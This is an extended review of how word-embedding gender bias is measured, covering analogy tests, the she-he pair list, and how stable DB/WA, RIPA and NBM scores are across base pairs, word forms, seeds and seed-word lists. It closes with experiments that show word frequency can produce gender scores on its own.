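*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) used analogies to test the quality of word embeddings. To answer "man is to king as woman is to ?", the method takes the vector of "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman", and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The search skips the three words in the question. In a good embedding, it finds "queen". Researchers still use this test, for example in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025).

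For a question of the form "a is to b as c is to ?", the method picks the word d with the highest value of cos(d, b − a + c). If all vectors have length 1, this is also the word with the highest value of

cos(d, b) + [cos(d, c) − cos(d, a)]

When a is "man" and c is "woman", the part in square brackets is the DB/WA gender score of the candidate answer. The method therefore adds up how similar a candidate is to b and how female it is.

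A made-up example shows how the two parts together determine the answer. Suppose "physician" has a cosine of 0.78 with "doctor" and a gender score of 0, while "nurse" has a cosine of 0.63 and a gender score of +0.20. The total is 0.78 for "physician" and 0.83 for "nurse", so "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" gives "nurse". If the gender score of "nurse" were only +0.10, the answer would be "physician".

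### The list of she-he analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues also built a procedure that doesn't need a starting word such as "doctor". It takes only the base pair (she, he) and scores every pair of words (u, v) in the vocabulary:

cos(she − he, u − v) if ‖u − v‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

A high score means that u differs from v in nearly the same direction as "she" differs from "he". The distance limit excludes pairs with unrelated meanings. For vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 qualify.

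They ran this on 26,377 lower-case words and phrases from the Google News embedding and showed the top 150 pairs to crowd workers in the United States. Ten workers judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five workers rated 72 of the pairs as appropriate, including queen:king and sister:brother. The paper counts 29 pairs as stereotyped. All ten workers chose midwife:doctor, and nine chose sewing:carpentry and nurse:surgeon. The text gives the threshold as five votes, but in the full list 29 pairs have six or more votes and nine more have exactly five.

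The workers' instructions gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype, which may have raised the votes for the medical pairs. The list also gets noisier further down. In their workshop paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected ratings for the top 1,000 pairs, which included sausages:buns, and 21% of the judgements were "stereotypical" and 32% "nonsensical".

Later researchers have treated the list as established. For example, *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) takes its test words from the list and attributes the sewing and carpentry pair to stereotypes in the training data.

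The computer programmer analogy isn't on the list. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that it came from ordinary vector arithmetic. The pair procedure could not have produced it, because Bolukbasi and colleagues searched only the 50,000 most frequent entries and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th.

### Forbidden answers

Nissim and colleagues object that the rule against returning an input word makes some analogies meaningless as tests of bias. The unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" is arguably "doctor", which the usual code cannot return. They changed the code to allow input words and ran three well-known queries on the Google News embedding. They also ran Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula, adapted to fix one word of the pair in advance.

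| Method | man : doctor :: woman : ? | he : doctor :: she : ? | man : computer programmer :: woman : ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector arithmetic, input words excluded | gynecologist | nurse | homemaker |
| Vector arithmetic, input words allowed | doctor | doctor | computer programmer |
| Pair formula, original vocabulary | midwife | nurse | (not in the vocabulary) |
| Pair formula, larger vocabulary | gynecologist | nurse | schoolteacher |

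The second row is little evidence against gender bias in the embedding, because vector arithmetic nearly always returns an input word if it can. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested this on a standard set of analogies that mostly have nothing to do with gender, and the answer was b in 93% of cases. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words, accuracy on the same set fell from 74% to 21%, and "man is to king as woman is to ?" gave "king".

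The reason is that b has a cosine of 1 with itself. In the made-up example, "nurse" could beat "doctor" only if its gender score were at least 0.37 higher, which is about seven standard deviations of the DB/WA scores in this embedding. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) derived the general condition in *Analogies minus analogy test*. Roughly, the right answer beats b only if the similarity between the two difference vectors is greater than the distance between b and the right answer, which is rare in practice.

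So the answer "doctor" doesn't show that the embedding is neutral, just as the answer "king" doesn't show that it has failed to relate "king" to "queen". The objection only removes one piece of evidence for bias. Nissim and colleagues state plainly that embeddings encode human biases.

They also show how much the answer depends on settings that have no known correct value. With the pair formula and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the answer to the "doctor" question is "doctors" at a distance limit of 0.8, "nurse" at 0.9, "midwife" at 1.0 and "woman" at 1.2. With 100,000 words, it is "gynecologist" at all of these limits, which may reflect the gender of the patients more than that of the doctors.

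Researchers also choose which queries to run and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper on racial bias by Manzini and colleagues, who accidentally reversed their queries and reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" when they had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Even with the queries reversed, they had looked through the top answers and found examples that seemed to confirm the bias they expected.

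### Whether similarity explains the answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that the computer programmer analogy isn't due to gender bias. If the vectors of a and c are close enough, b − a + c is close to b, so the answer must be a word close to b, whatever relation a and c have. "Man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, and each is the other's nearest neighbour. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" have a cosine of 0.50, while the average for random pairs of words is 0.13. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "homemaker" appears because it is similar to "computer programmer", and they suspect that this similarity is noise.

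To support this, they asked "man is to apple as woman is to ?" and got "apples". They then repeated the question with 550 word pairs from the standard test set that have no gender relation, such as countries and their capitals, replacing "apple" with the first word of each pair. Vector arithmetic still produced the second word in 22% of cases, and in 76% of cases for plurals.

Linzen's results support the same conclusion. In his SGNS embedding, returning the nearest neighbour of b, without using a or c, solved 70% of the plurals and an average of about 24% across all categories. For pairs without a gender relation, then, adding "woman" and subtracting "man" works about as well as returning b's nearest neighbour. But when Linzen used the correct a and c for each category, the average rose to 60%. Similarity and the difference vector each explain a good part of the success of analogies.

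It is also doubtful whether "man" and "woman" are close enough for the limit argument to settle the matter. At a cosine of 0.77, the difference between their normalised vectors has a length of √(2 − 2 × 0.77), or 0.68, which is large relative to the vectors' own length of 1. This hardly matters for "apple", presumably because the words nearest to it all have gender scores close to zero, so the result depends on similarity. "Homemaker" is different because it had the most female score of all the occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined.

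The gendered words in an analogy query must contribute something to the answer. If only similarity to the occupation word mattered, swapping "man" and "woman" would make no difference, but Nissim and colleagues report that it changes the answer for "doctor". Their table also lists "gynecologist" for (man, woman) but "nurse" for (he, she), although each word's similarity to "doctor" is the same in both queries.

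For "computer programmer", running the swapped query would be a simple check, as would listing the phrase's nearest neighbours. Similarity could explain the whole result if "homemaker" were the nearest, but if many words were nearer, its gender score must have raised it above them. Zhang and colleagues report neither check, so their explanation remains a conjecture. The formula best fits a middle position, in which similarity makes "homemaker" a candidate and its female score helps rank it first.

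Zhang and colleagues extend their criticism to the pair procedure. They give its distance condition as ‖u − v‖ = 1, which would mean a cosine of exactly 0.5, and conclude that the procedure simply returns pairs of similar words. Both 2016 papers by Bolukbasi and colleagues instead give an upper limit, ‖u − v‖ ≤ 1. This correction doesn't answer the criticism by itself, because an upper limit also admits only similar pairs. The bigger problem is that the criticism leaves out how the procedure ranks the pairs it admits. Written out, the score is

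cos(she − he, u − v) = [DB(u) − DB(v)] / (‖she − he‖ ‖u − v‖)

The numerator is the difference between the two words' gender scores. "Apple" and "apples" may be very similar, but if their gender scores are equal, the pair scores zero. If the gender scores differ, a smaller distance between the words makes the fraction larger, but similarity alone can't put a pair on the list. The vocabulary contains about 348 million possible pairs, so even if only one in 10,000 met the distance limit, about 35,000 would be candidates for the 150 places. None of the 150 pairs consists of a word and its plural.

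Bolukbasi and colleagues had come across the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe. When they generated pairs by plain vector arithmetic, they got petite:diminutive, tripled:doubled and "seventh inning":"eighth inning". Most of these pairs seemed to have little to do with gender, so they ranked pairs by direction instead.

The SemBias test set allows a more direct check. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) describes its 440 items, each of which contains a pair that differs in gender by definition (headmaster:headmistress), a stereotyped pair (manager:secretary) and two pairs of words with similar meanings but no gender relation (such as treble:bass). The researcher records which pair lies closest to the direction "he" minus "she". If only similarity mattered, the ungendered pairs should be closest about as often as the others.

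### What carries over to gender scores

The computer programmer analogy provides no evidence about the gender score of "computer programmer". The formula adds each candidate answer's gender score to its similarity to b, which here is "computer programmer". The gender score of b affects the result only if b is itself a candidate. "Computer programmer" could have a neutral or even a female score, and the formula could still return "homemaker".

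The two main objections to analogy tests are that their results depend on a list of forbidden answers and on similarity to a third word. Neither objection applies to gender scores. A gender score can also be zero, whereas an analogy query always returns a word, however weak the association.

The list of 150 pairs ranks each pair by the difference between its two words' gender scores. The similarity argument therefore doesn't apply to it, but the list also can't independently confirm the scores. If training exaggerates the female score of "nurse", that will also move nurse:surgeon up the list.

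One doubt that does carry over is whether the difference between "she" and "he" represents only gender. Fournier and colleagues showed that difference vectors can be parallel simply because the words fall into two groups. If country names occupy one region of the embedding and capitals another, the difference between France and Paris will resemble both the difference between China and Beijing and the difference between France and Beijing. They therefore tested whether correctly matched pairs are more parallel than shuffled ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the Google News embedding, grammatical inflections such as plurals scored 0.85, but relations based on knowledge of the world, such as capitals, scored only 0.56.

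Weak matching of this kind is a bigger problem for analogies than for gender scores. An analogy has to lead from "king" to "queen" specifically, while a gender score only requires female words to lie further along the direction than male ones. But a direction that separates two groups of words can also reflect any other difference between them, including the topics of the articles that mention women.

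## Stability tests: changing the pair, the word form, the formula and the random seed

If the difference between "she" and "he" reflects more than gender, another base pair may give different scores. Researchers have tested this, along with other choices that should matter little, such as whether the target word is singular or plural. These tests check reliability, which is how consistent a measure's results are when incidental choices change. A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, but if "surgeon" scores as male with one pair and female with another, neither score alone is good evidence of a stereotype.

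### Ten pairs and 320 professions

Zhang and colleagues scored a standard list of 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of ten gender pairs, including (she, he), (mother, father), (gal, guy) and (mary, john). They treated each pair as an annotator who labels every profession male or female, and calculated how well the annotators agreed.

Two annotators who toss coins will agree half the time, so the usual statistic, kappa, counts only agreement beyond chance:

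κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two pairs each label half the professions female, chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 72.5% of professions, kappa is 0.225/0.5, or 0.45. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two.

Across the ten pairs, kappa was 0.45 for DB/WA, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for NBM. If male and female labels are about equally common, two pairs typically disagree on 27% of professions under DB/WA, 29% under RIPA and 35% under NBM. If one label is much more common, the same kappa means fewer disagreements, because chance agreement is higher. All ten pairs gave the same direction for only about a quarter of professions under DB/WA or RIPA, and for fewer than 15% under NBM.

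Changing the pair also changed the size of the scores. Zhang and colleagues counted a change as relevant if it was at least one standard deviation of ordinary words' scores. By this standard, 69% of pair changes were relevant for DB/WA, 66% for RIPA and 71% for NBM.

They also made two smaller changes, capitalising the base pair from (she, he) to (She, He) and changing the form of the target word. The embedding has separate vectors for "professor", "professors", "Professor" and "PROFESSOR", and 230 of the professions have all four forms. The table gives the kappa values, averaged over the ten pairs except in the first row.

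| What changes | DB/WA | RIPA | NBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base pair | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Capital letters in the base pair | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Target word from singular to plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Target word capitalised | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Target word in all capitals | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

With the pair (she, he), for instance, "surgeon" is male under DB/WA and "surgeons" is female.

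Agreement between the lowercase and capitalized forms of a pair varied widely around the average. (she, he) and (She, He) agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.65 for DB/WA and 0.80 for RIPA. (gal, guy) and (Gal, Guy) barely agreed (0.03 and 0.04), perhaps because "Guy" is also a man's first name. Researchers can therefore reduce some of the instability by avoiding odd pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that neutral pairs of linguistic opposites, such as (she, he) and (man, woman), were the most robust, though even these varied.

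Of the three measures, NBM was the least sensitive to the form of the target word and the most sensitive to the base pair. It is less sensitive to word form because forms such as "professor" and "professors" share many of their 100 nearest neighbours. These neighbours also resemble each other, so a new pair tends to shift many of them in the same direction, which changes their average.

### Why similar pairs disagree

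The ten gender difference vectors, such as "she" minus "he" and "mother" minus "father", have a mean cosine of 0.5 with each other. Zhang and colleagues found that differences between randomly chosen words had a mean cosine of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the gender pairs clearly have something in common. But a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so two pairs can still give the same word quite different scores.

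Zhang and colleagues don't calculate how much disagreement to expect from this angle alone, but simple geometry gives an estimate. Each gender direction divides the space into a female half and a male half. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, so are the boundaries between their halves, and a word's score changes sign if the word lies between the two boundaries. In the plane of the two directions, the area between the boundaries is two wedges of 60 degrees each, or 120 degrees out of 360, so the score of a word whose vector points in a random direction will change sign one time in three. Observed agreement is then 2/3 and chance agreement 1/2, so kappa is (2/3 − 1/2)/(1/2), or about 0.33.

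The observed value for DB/WA was 0.45, so professions were only somewhat more consistent than randomly oriented words would be. Two pairs would disagree on about 88 of 320 professions, compared with 107 of 320 randomly oriented words. Most of the instability comes from the angles between the pairs rather than from the professions themselves.

Even the difference between 0.33 and 0.45 may not come from stereotypes. About thirty of the 320 words are gendered by definition, such as "actress", "businesswoman", "policeman" and "nun", and any sensible pair should give them the same sign. If all of these keep their sign and the other professions behave like randomly oriented words, kappa rises to about 0.39. The same assumptions predict that about 26% of the list will keep one direction under all ten pairs, which is close to the quarter that Zhang and colleagues found. (For randomly oriented words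 alone, the figure is 2/11, or 18%, if every two directions are exactly 60 degrees apart.)

These calculations are rough, because real word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions and the ten pairs are not equally far apart. Even if the calculations were exact, they would not show that the scores are meaningless, because two directions 60 degrees apart give randomly oriented words scores that have a correlation of 0.5. Roughly half the variance in a single-pair score is then common to all the pairs, and half is specific to the pair the researcher chose.

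The changes in size are harder to explain this way. If two scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5, they should differ by more than one standard deviation about 32% of the time, but the observed figure was about twice that. One possible reason is that professions have larger scores than ordinary words, both in the part the pairs share and in the part they don't. The standard deviation comes from the whole vocabulary, which includes many words that have little to do with people.

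Under the geometric account, pairs with more similar difference vectors should agree on more professions. Zhang and colleagues found a high correlation between similarity and agreement for each of the ten pairs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed that RIPA is robust to the choice of pair if the pairs' difference vectors are nearly the same, and gave replacing (man, woman) with (king, queen) as an example of a harmless change. When Zhang and colleagues made that replacement, 91 of the 320 professions (28%) changed direction. For randomly oriented words, that rate would correspond to an angle of about 51 degrees between the two difference vectors, so the example probably doesn't meet the claim's own condition.

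### Words that are nearly neutral

Kappa treats every change of sign alike, so a word whose score moves from +0.01 to −0.01 counts as a disagreement even though both scores are close to neutral. If most professions were nearly neutral, even a good measure would have a low kappa.

DB/WA scores have a standard deviation of 0.053. If half of their variance is specific to the pair, that part has a standard deviation of about 0.037. A word whose average score over many pairs is +0.01 would then come out as male with about 39% of pairs, while a more strongly gendered word, with an average of +0.10, would do so with fewer than 1%.

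But the reply can explain only part of the result. Changing the pair moved a score by at least 0.053 about two thirds of the time, so many changes were not trivial movements around zero. If professions vary more between pairs than ordinary words do, the estimate for the word at +0.10 is also too optimistic.

The problem affects any study that uses only the sign of the score. *Guilt by Association* (2026) sorts concepts into female-associated and male-associated by the sign of their WA score, using five words for each gender. Female-labelled concepts average +0.073 and male-labelled ones −0.038, but some score only +0.003 or −0.003. A slightly different word list could easily change the sign of such small scores. A study could reduce this problem by leaving out concepts with scores close to zero, or by reporting the range of scores over several pairs.

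*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) gives each word's minimum, median and maximum RIPA, using many pairs and ten separately trained embeddings. It warns that the way words are paired can affect the scores significantly.

### Are "surgeon" and "surgeons" the same word?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the social bias attached to a profession shouldn't change much between its singular and plural forms. They acknowledge that different forms occur in different contexts, and that their conditions need not hold for every word because of noise and implicit bias. But they argue that the conditions should hold most of the time if the measures reliably detect social bias.

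The word-form results are less damaging if the score is supposed to measure a pattern of mention, because "surgeon" and "surgeons" may be mentioned differently. News articles might use the singular mostly for named individuals and the plural for the profession as a group. "Professor" with a capital letter is often a title before a name, and a word in all capitals may come from a headline. The different scores could then correctly describe different passages. This could be tested by comparing the scores with co-occurrence counts for each form in the same corpus.

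This defence doesn't work if the score is supposed to measure what people believe about surgeons, because nobody holds one stereotype about a surgeon and the opposite one about surgeons. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about beliefs would at least need to combine the singular and plural scores and explain why they differ.

### Retraining with a different random seed

The Google News embedding is a single set of vectors, so tests on it can't show how much a score depends on the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a training run. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained their own embeddings on two Reddit forums, AskScience and AskHistorians, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each corpus they trained 32 SGNS and 32 GloVe embeddings, changing only the seed within each set. They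 scored words using 23 base pairs and each of the three formulas.

They measured agreement between runs with the intra-class correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in a table of scores that comes from real differences between its rows. In simplified form,

ICC = V(rows) / [V(rows) + V(runs) + V(error)]

where V stands for variance and each column of the table is one training run. If the rows have a variance of 4, and the runs and random error together add 1, the ICC is 0.8. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

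Most words and most base pairs had an ICC above 0.6, whichever formula Du and colleagues used. Very low values were rare. In the SGNS embeddings of Wikipedia, about one in 10,000 common words had an ICC below 0.5, compared with one in 1,000 words in the full vocabulary. Scores were more reliable for frequent words and for words whose vectors changed little between runs. The training method explained 18% of the variation in reliability between words, the corpus about 1% and the formula 0.4%.

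Du and colleagues calculated the ICC of a base pair from a table with one row per target word, so a high value means that the pair distinguishes between words in much the same way in every run. They calculated the ICC of a target word from a table with one row per base pair, so a word has a high ICC if its scores vary much more between base pairs than between training runs. A word with the same score for every pair would have an ICC near zero, even if its score hardly changed from run to run.

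The good results for target words show that the random seed usually matters less than the choice of base pair, and the large differences between pairs help to raise the ICC. These results therefore don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings.

Changing the seed also leaves the text the same, so it doesn't show how much a score depends on which articles are in the corpus. Researchers can test this by bootstrapping, which means drawing documents at random from the corpus, with repeats, and training a new embedding on each sample. This test is especially important for the small corpora that social scientists often use. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes a simpler check for historical texts. Before any bias is measured, the check compares each word's 20 nearest neighbours over five training runs and uses the results to choose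 an embedding. Scores from an embedding that someone else trained only once, such as the Google News one, still depend on the random choices made in that training run.

### Why a high alpha is compatible with a low kappa

Du and colleagues also tested whether the 23 base pairs agree with each other, and here they seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues directly. They report that a target word's scores are generally consistent across pairs. Their statistic was Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing:

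α = [n / (n − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the items' variances) / (variance of their total)]

Here each base pair is an item, like a question in a questionnaire, and n is the number of items. If the items agree, their total varies much more than it would if they were independent, and alpha is close to 1. Researchers usually regard an alpha of at least 0.7 as acceptable. The set of 23 pairs generally reached this level, though alpha varied with the corpus, the training method and the formula.

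The contradiction disappears once the number of pairs is taken into account. If all items have the same variance and r is the average correlation between two of them, the formula becomes

α = n r / [1 + (n − 1) r]

Setting n to 23 and α to 0.7 gives r = 0.7/7.6, or about 0.09, so 23 base pairs can have an acceptable alpha even if any two of them are almost unrelated. The next table shows how alpha and changes of sign depend on the average correlation. The last column assumes that scores are normally distributed around zero.

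| Average correlation between two pairs | Alpha for 23 pairs | Words that change sign between two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.70 | 47% |
| 0.30 | 0.91 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 20% |

Alpha measures the reliability of the average over all 23 pairs, while kappa measures how well individual pairs agree, so both papers can be right. Together they indicate that a score from one pair is unreliable, but an average over many pairs can be reliable. Similarly, if the directions of all the pairs are 60 degrees apart, two single pairs would disagree on the sign of about 33% of randomly oriented words, while two averages of ten different pairs each would disagree on about 14%.

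A high alpha doesn't show that the average measures a stereotype, or even gender. In the geometric calculation, ten pairs with a mean cosine of 0.5 would have an alpha of 0.91 for words that point in random directions. The scores agree because the pairs are similar, whatever they have in common.

Du and colleagues also calculated alpha for six groups of eight target words each, such as "algebra", "geometry" and "equations" for mathematics. Most groups reached 0.7, but the results depended on the corpus. The mathematics words had a consistently high alpha in AskScience and a low, very variable one in AskHistorians. These alphas can also mislead, because Du and colleagues calculated them from how each word's score varies across the base pairs. Alpha rises if changing the pair moves all eight scores in the same direction, so a group can seem consistent because its scores are all unstable in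 the same way.

### Changing the formula

With the same base pair, DB/WA and RIPA usually agree on the direction of bias. Zhang and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.83 between them, ranging from 0.64 for (woman, man) to 0.96 for (female, male). NBM agreed less with both, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.49. They concluded that the choice of pair matters more than the choice between DB/WA and RIPA.

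Du and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. The ICC between the three formulas was generally low, and they suggest that the formulas may measure very different aspects of gender bias. But they also report high correlations between the formulas, at 0.92 between DB/WA and RIPA, 0.90 between DB/WA and NBM, and 0.84 between RIPA and NBM.

Differences in scale could explain much of this. Multiplying one list of numbers by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with another list, but it does change the ICC. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 10, 20, 30 have a correlation of 1 but an ICC of only 0.20. The three formulas produce scores on very different scales. Given the standard deviations of those scores in the Google News embedding, the ICC would be only 0.56 even if the scores were perfectly correlated. With the correlations that Du and colleagues report, the ICC would be about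 0.48, which counts as poor, but it would be about 0.89 if the scores were first put on a common scale.

Du and colleagues define consistency in terms of normalised magnitudes, but the calculation they describe has no normalising step. If they did leave it out, their low ICC mostly reflects differences in scale between the formulas. That would fit their finding that the training method accounted for 43% of the variation in agreement between formulas, because SGNS and GloVe can produce vectors of different lengths, which would change the scale of RIPA but not that of DB/WA.

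### Choosing the gendered words

Averaging over many pairs still requires choosing which words to include. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. (Researchers call the words in these lists "seed words", which are unrelated to random seeds.) Seven of the 18 papers reused lists from earlier work on bias, and the reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear.

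To test whether the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno took six published lists of female words and measured how close each was to a group of unpleasant words in two collections of book reviews. All six lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography. A scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could therefore reach different conclusions with different lists. One list included "nanny" as a female word, along with "baker", "counselor" and "socialite", so using it to test whether nannies are stereotyped as female would assume the answer.

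Lists can also differ in how well they separate the genders. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the vocabulary of a Wikipedia embedding along the direction defined by each pair of lists, then compared the average ranks of the female and male words. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pair of lists of family words such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.91. A pair that included "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" in one list and "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards" in the other scored only 0.38.

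How the words are paired also matters if the gender direction is a principal component, as it was for Bolukbasi and colleagues. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs in an embedding of *New York Times* articles, so that "she" might be matched with "father", no single direction stood out, and the words at the two ends of the component were no longer clearly female and male. Averaging the differences avoids this problem, because the average of the female vectors minus the average of the male vectors is the same however the words are paired.

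van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study with their own code and reproduced most of the results. The main exception was the general claim that lists with similar meanings produce a less distinct direction. This held for the Wikipedia and newspaper text but not for the book reviews, where the relationship was almost absent or slightly reversed.

The choice of pair can reverse a finding about an entire vocabulary. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, report that words that score as more male tend to be more abstract. To check this outside English, they scored 23,758 Dutch words using five pairs and compared the scores with people's ratings of how concrete each word is. The correlation was −0.27, so more male words were less concrete. With the Dutch pair for "man" and "woman"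 alone, it was +0.24. The words that this pair scored as most male were mostly informal terms for a foolish or idle man, and those it scored as most female included abstract nouns such as the Dutch for "motherhood" and "sexuality", so the scores reflected differences of style and topic as well as gender.

The Dutch pronouns for "he" and "she" gave +0.37, because the word for "she" also means "they". In Estonian, the pair for "man" and "woman" also reversed the result, giving +0.05, while five pairs together gave −0.12.

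Averages over several pairs were much more stable. In Dutch and Estonian, the correlation stayed negative when Guilbeault and Desikan left out any one of the five pairs, and when they used ten. They had chosen the five Dutch pairs before looking at any results, and they also published the results for the ambiguous pronouns, which makes it less likely that they picked the pairs to suit the conclusion. In Indonesian, though, the correlation was −0.03 with five pairs and +0.05 with ten, and they treated it as inconclusive.

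Averaging several pairs removes only the peculiarities that differ between them. In the *New York Times* embedding that Antoniak and Mimno trained on articles from April to June 2016, the words at the male end of the ten-pair direction included "his" and "himself", but also "baseball", "pitching" and "Syndergaard", a New York Mets pitcher. If "he", "his" and "himself" all occur often in baseball reports, every pair that uses them will be shifted towards baseball words, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't correct the shift.

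## Experiments that change the training text

The words in nearly all gender pairs also differ in frequency, and large corpora usually contain more male nouns and pronouns than female ones. In the English Wikipedia of April 2021, eight common male words such as "he", "his" and "son" occur 24.8 million times, while their eight female counterparts occur 8.4 million times. Averaging over the pairs does not remove this imbalance. Researchers have tested whether word counts alone can produce a gender score by changing the text, retraining the embedding and scoring the words again.

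### Wikipedia with its words in random order

Valentini and colleagues trained SGNS and GloVe on this Wikipedia text and scored about 222,000 words. Each word's score was its mean cosine with the eight female words minus its mean cosine with the eight male words. Common words tended to score as male with both methods, and rare words tended to score as female with GloVe. Two ready-made embeddings showed similar patterns. In the Google News embedding, the shift towards male scores was large but affected only about the 100 most frequent words. In a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and news text, it affected about the 3,200 most frequent words.

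This could be a fact about the text, since common words might occur more often in male contexts or be linked to male words through second-order association. To test this, Valentini and colleagues moved all 1.7 billion words of the corpus to random positions. This preserved each word's count but removed its context, so "nurse" was no more connected with "she" than "gravel" was. They made five shuffled versions, trained embeddings on each and averaged the scores.

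With both SGNS and GloVe, more frequent words still scored as more male after the text was shuffled. Rare words scored as female on average with GloVe and as slightly male with SGNS. Since the shuffled text contains no stereotypes, these scores must come from the word counts and the training procedure, which makes them an embedding artifact.

The size of the artifact is harder to judge. Valentini and colleagues calculated an effect size for each frequency group by dividing its mean score by the standard deviation within the group. The effect size was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. But in shuffled text, the scores of words with similar frequency differ only by chance, so the standard deviation may be very small. If so, a large effect size shows that nearly all of these scores have the same sign, but not that they are far from zero. Effect sizes from the original Wikipedia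 text are more informative because scores there also vary for reasons other than chance. SGNS still gave medium to large effect sizes for common words in that text.

The log ratio computed from counts alone showed no clear trend with frequency in either version of the text, but it leaned slightly male at all frequencies, even after shuffling. Small counts may explain part of this lean, because the logarithm of a noisy count is on average a little lower than the logarithm of the expected count μ, by about 1/(2μ). For example, if chance alone would put a word near female words 10 times and near male words 30 times, the shortfall is 0.05 on the female side and 0.017 on the male side, so the average log ratio is about −0.03 when it should be zero. This shortfall shrinks as words become more common, but the lean also appeared among common words, so it probably has another cause as well.

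### How training produces a frequency direction

In the idealised account of SGNS, the dot product of a centre word's vector with a neighbour's vector depends only on the two words' PMI. In shuffled text every PMI is close to zero, so every dot product should be about the same. Centre words with the same dot products with all neighbours must have the same vector, so training pushes all centre words towards a single vector.

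How close a word's vector gets to this shared vector depends on how common the word is. The program adjusts a common word's vector millions of times, which brings it close. A word with 100 occurrences gets far fewer adjustments, and its few neighbours are a chance sample, so its vector ends up somewhere less predictable.

The measurements fit this account. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) compared 500 random pairs of words for each combination of frequencies in shuffled text. Common words had high cosines with each other in SGNS, GloVe and FastText (a relative of SGNS that also learns vectors for parts of words). In SGNS, the vectors of rare words were more spread out. The two directions of greatest variation among the vectors closely tracked word frequency, and this also held, though less strongly, for embeddings of the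 original text. The frequency pattern in SGNS became more pronounced over successive passes through the shuffled corpus.

A little algebra shows how this affects a gender score. Let u be a vector of length 1 in the shared direction. If the remaining parts of the vectors are unrelated to each other, then cos(w, x) is about cos(w, u) × cos(x, u), and the DB/WA score becomes

score(w) ≈ cos(w, u) × [cos(she, u) − cos(he, u)]

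Because "he" is more common than "she", it lies closer to u, so the part in brackets is negative and the word scores as male. As an invented example, suppose the cosine with u is 0.95 for "he" and 0.90 for "she". A common target word with a cosine of 0.9 then scores −0.045 (nearly one standard deviation in the Google News embedding), and a rare one with a cosine of 0.2 scores −0.01. SGNS showed the same pattern in shuffled text.

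In GloVe, by contrast, vectors trained on the original Wikipedia text were fairly similar for words of similar frequency and dissimilar for words of very different frequency. A rare target word should then be more similar to "she", the rarer of the two pronouns, which would explain why rare words get female scores.

Valentini and colleagues tried 78 combinations of method, window size, number of noise words and other options, and in all of them the similarity of two words depended on their frequency. This was still true when they replaced the cosine with a measure based on the distance between vectors. They didn't test RIPA, which uses vector lengths as well as directions. In theory, RIPA would be zero for every word in shuffled text, but only if training had reached the exact solution.

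### Deleting sentences that contain "he"

Shuffled text is unlike the text social scientists study. In a second experiment, Valentini and colleagues kept the Wikipedia text readable and mainly changed how often "he" appeared. They deleted random sentences containing "he" to reduce its count from about 12 million to one million, then to 100,000 and then to 10,000. The count of "she" fell only from about 3.5 million to 3.3 million. They retrained the embeddings each time and scored 4,384 words with the pair (she, he).

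Deleting these sentences at random leaves the mix of words around "he" about the same. If "surgeon" made up one in 5,000 of the words near "he" before, it should still do so afterwards. The log ratio from the previous sections would therefore hardly change, and neither should a measure of association. But the embedding scores did change, in a different way for each training method.

| Method | Common target words, as "he" becomes rarer | Rarer target words, as "he" becomes rarer |
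|---|---|---|
| SGNS | Scores become more female | Little change |
| FastText | Scores become more female | Scores become more female |
| GloVe | Scores become more female | Scores become more male |

With FastText, the average score in every group of words was female once "he" was rare enough. A researcher who looked up a single word might then report that it was strongly associated with women, without noticing that almost all the other words were too.

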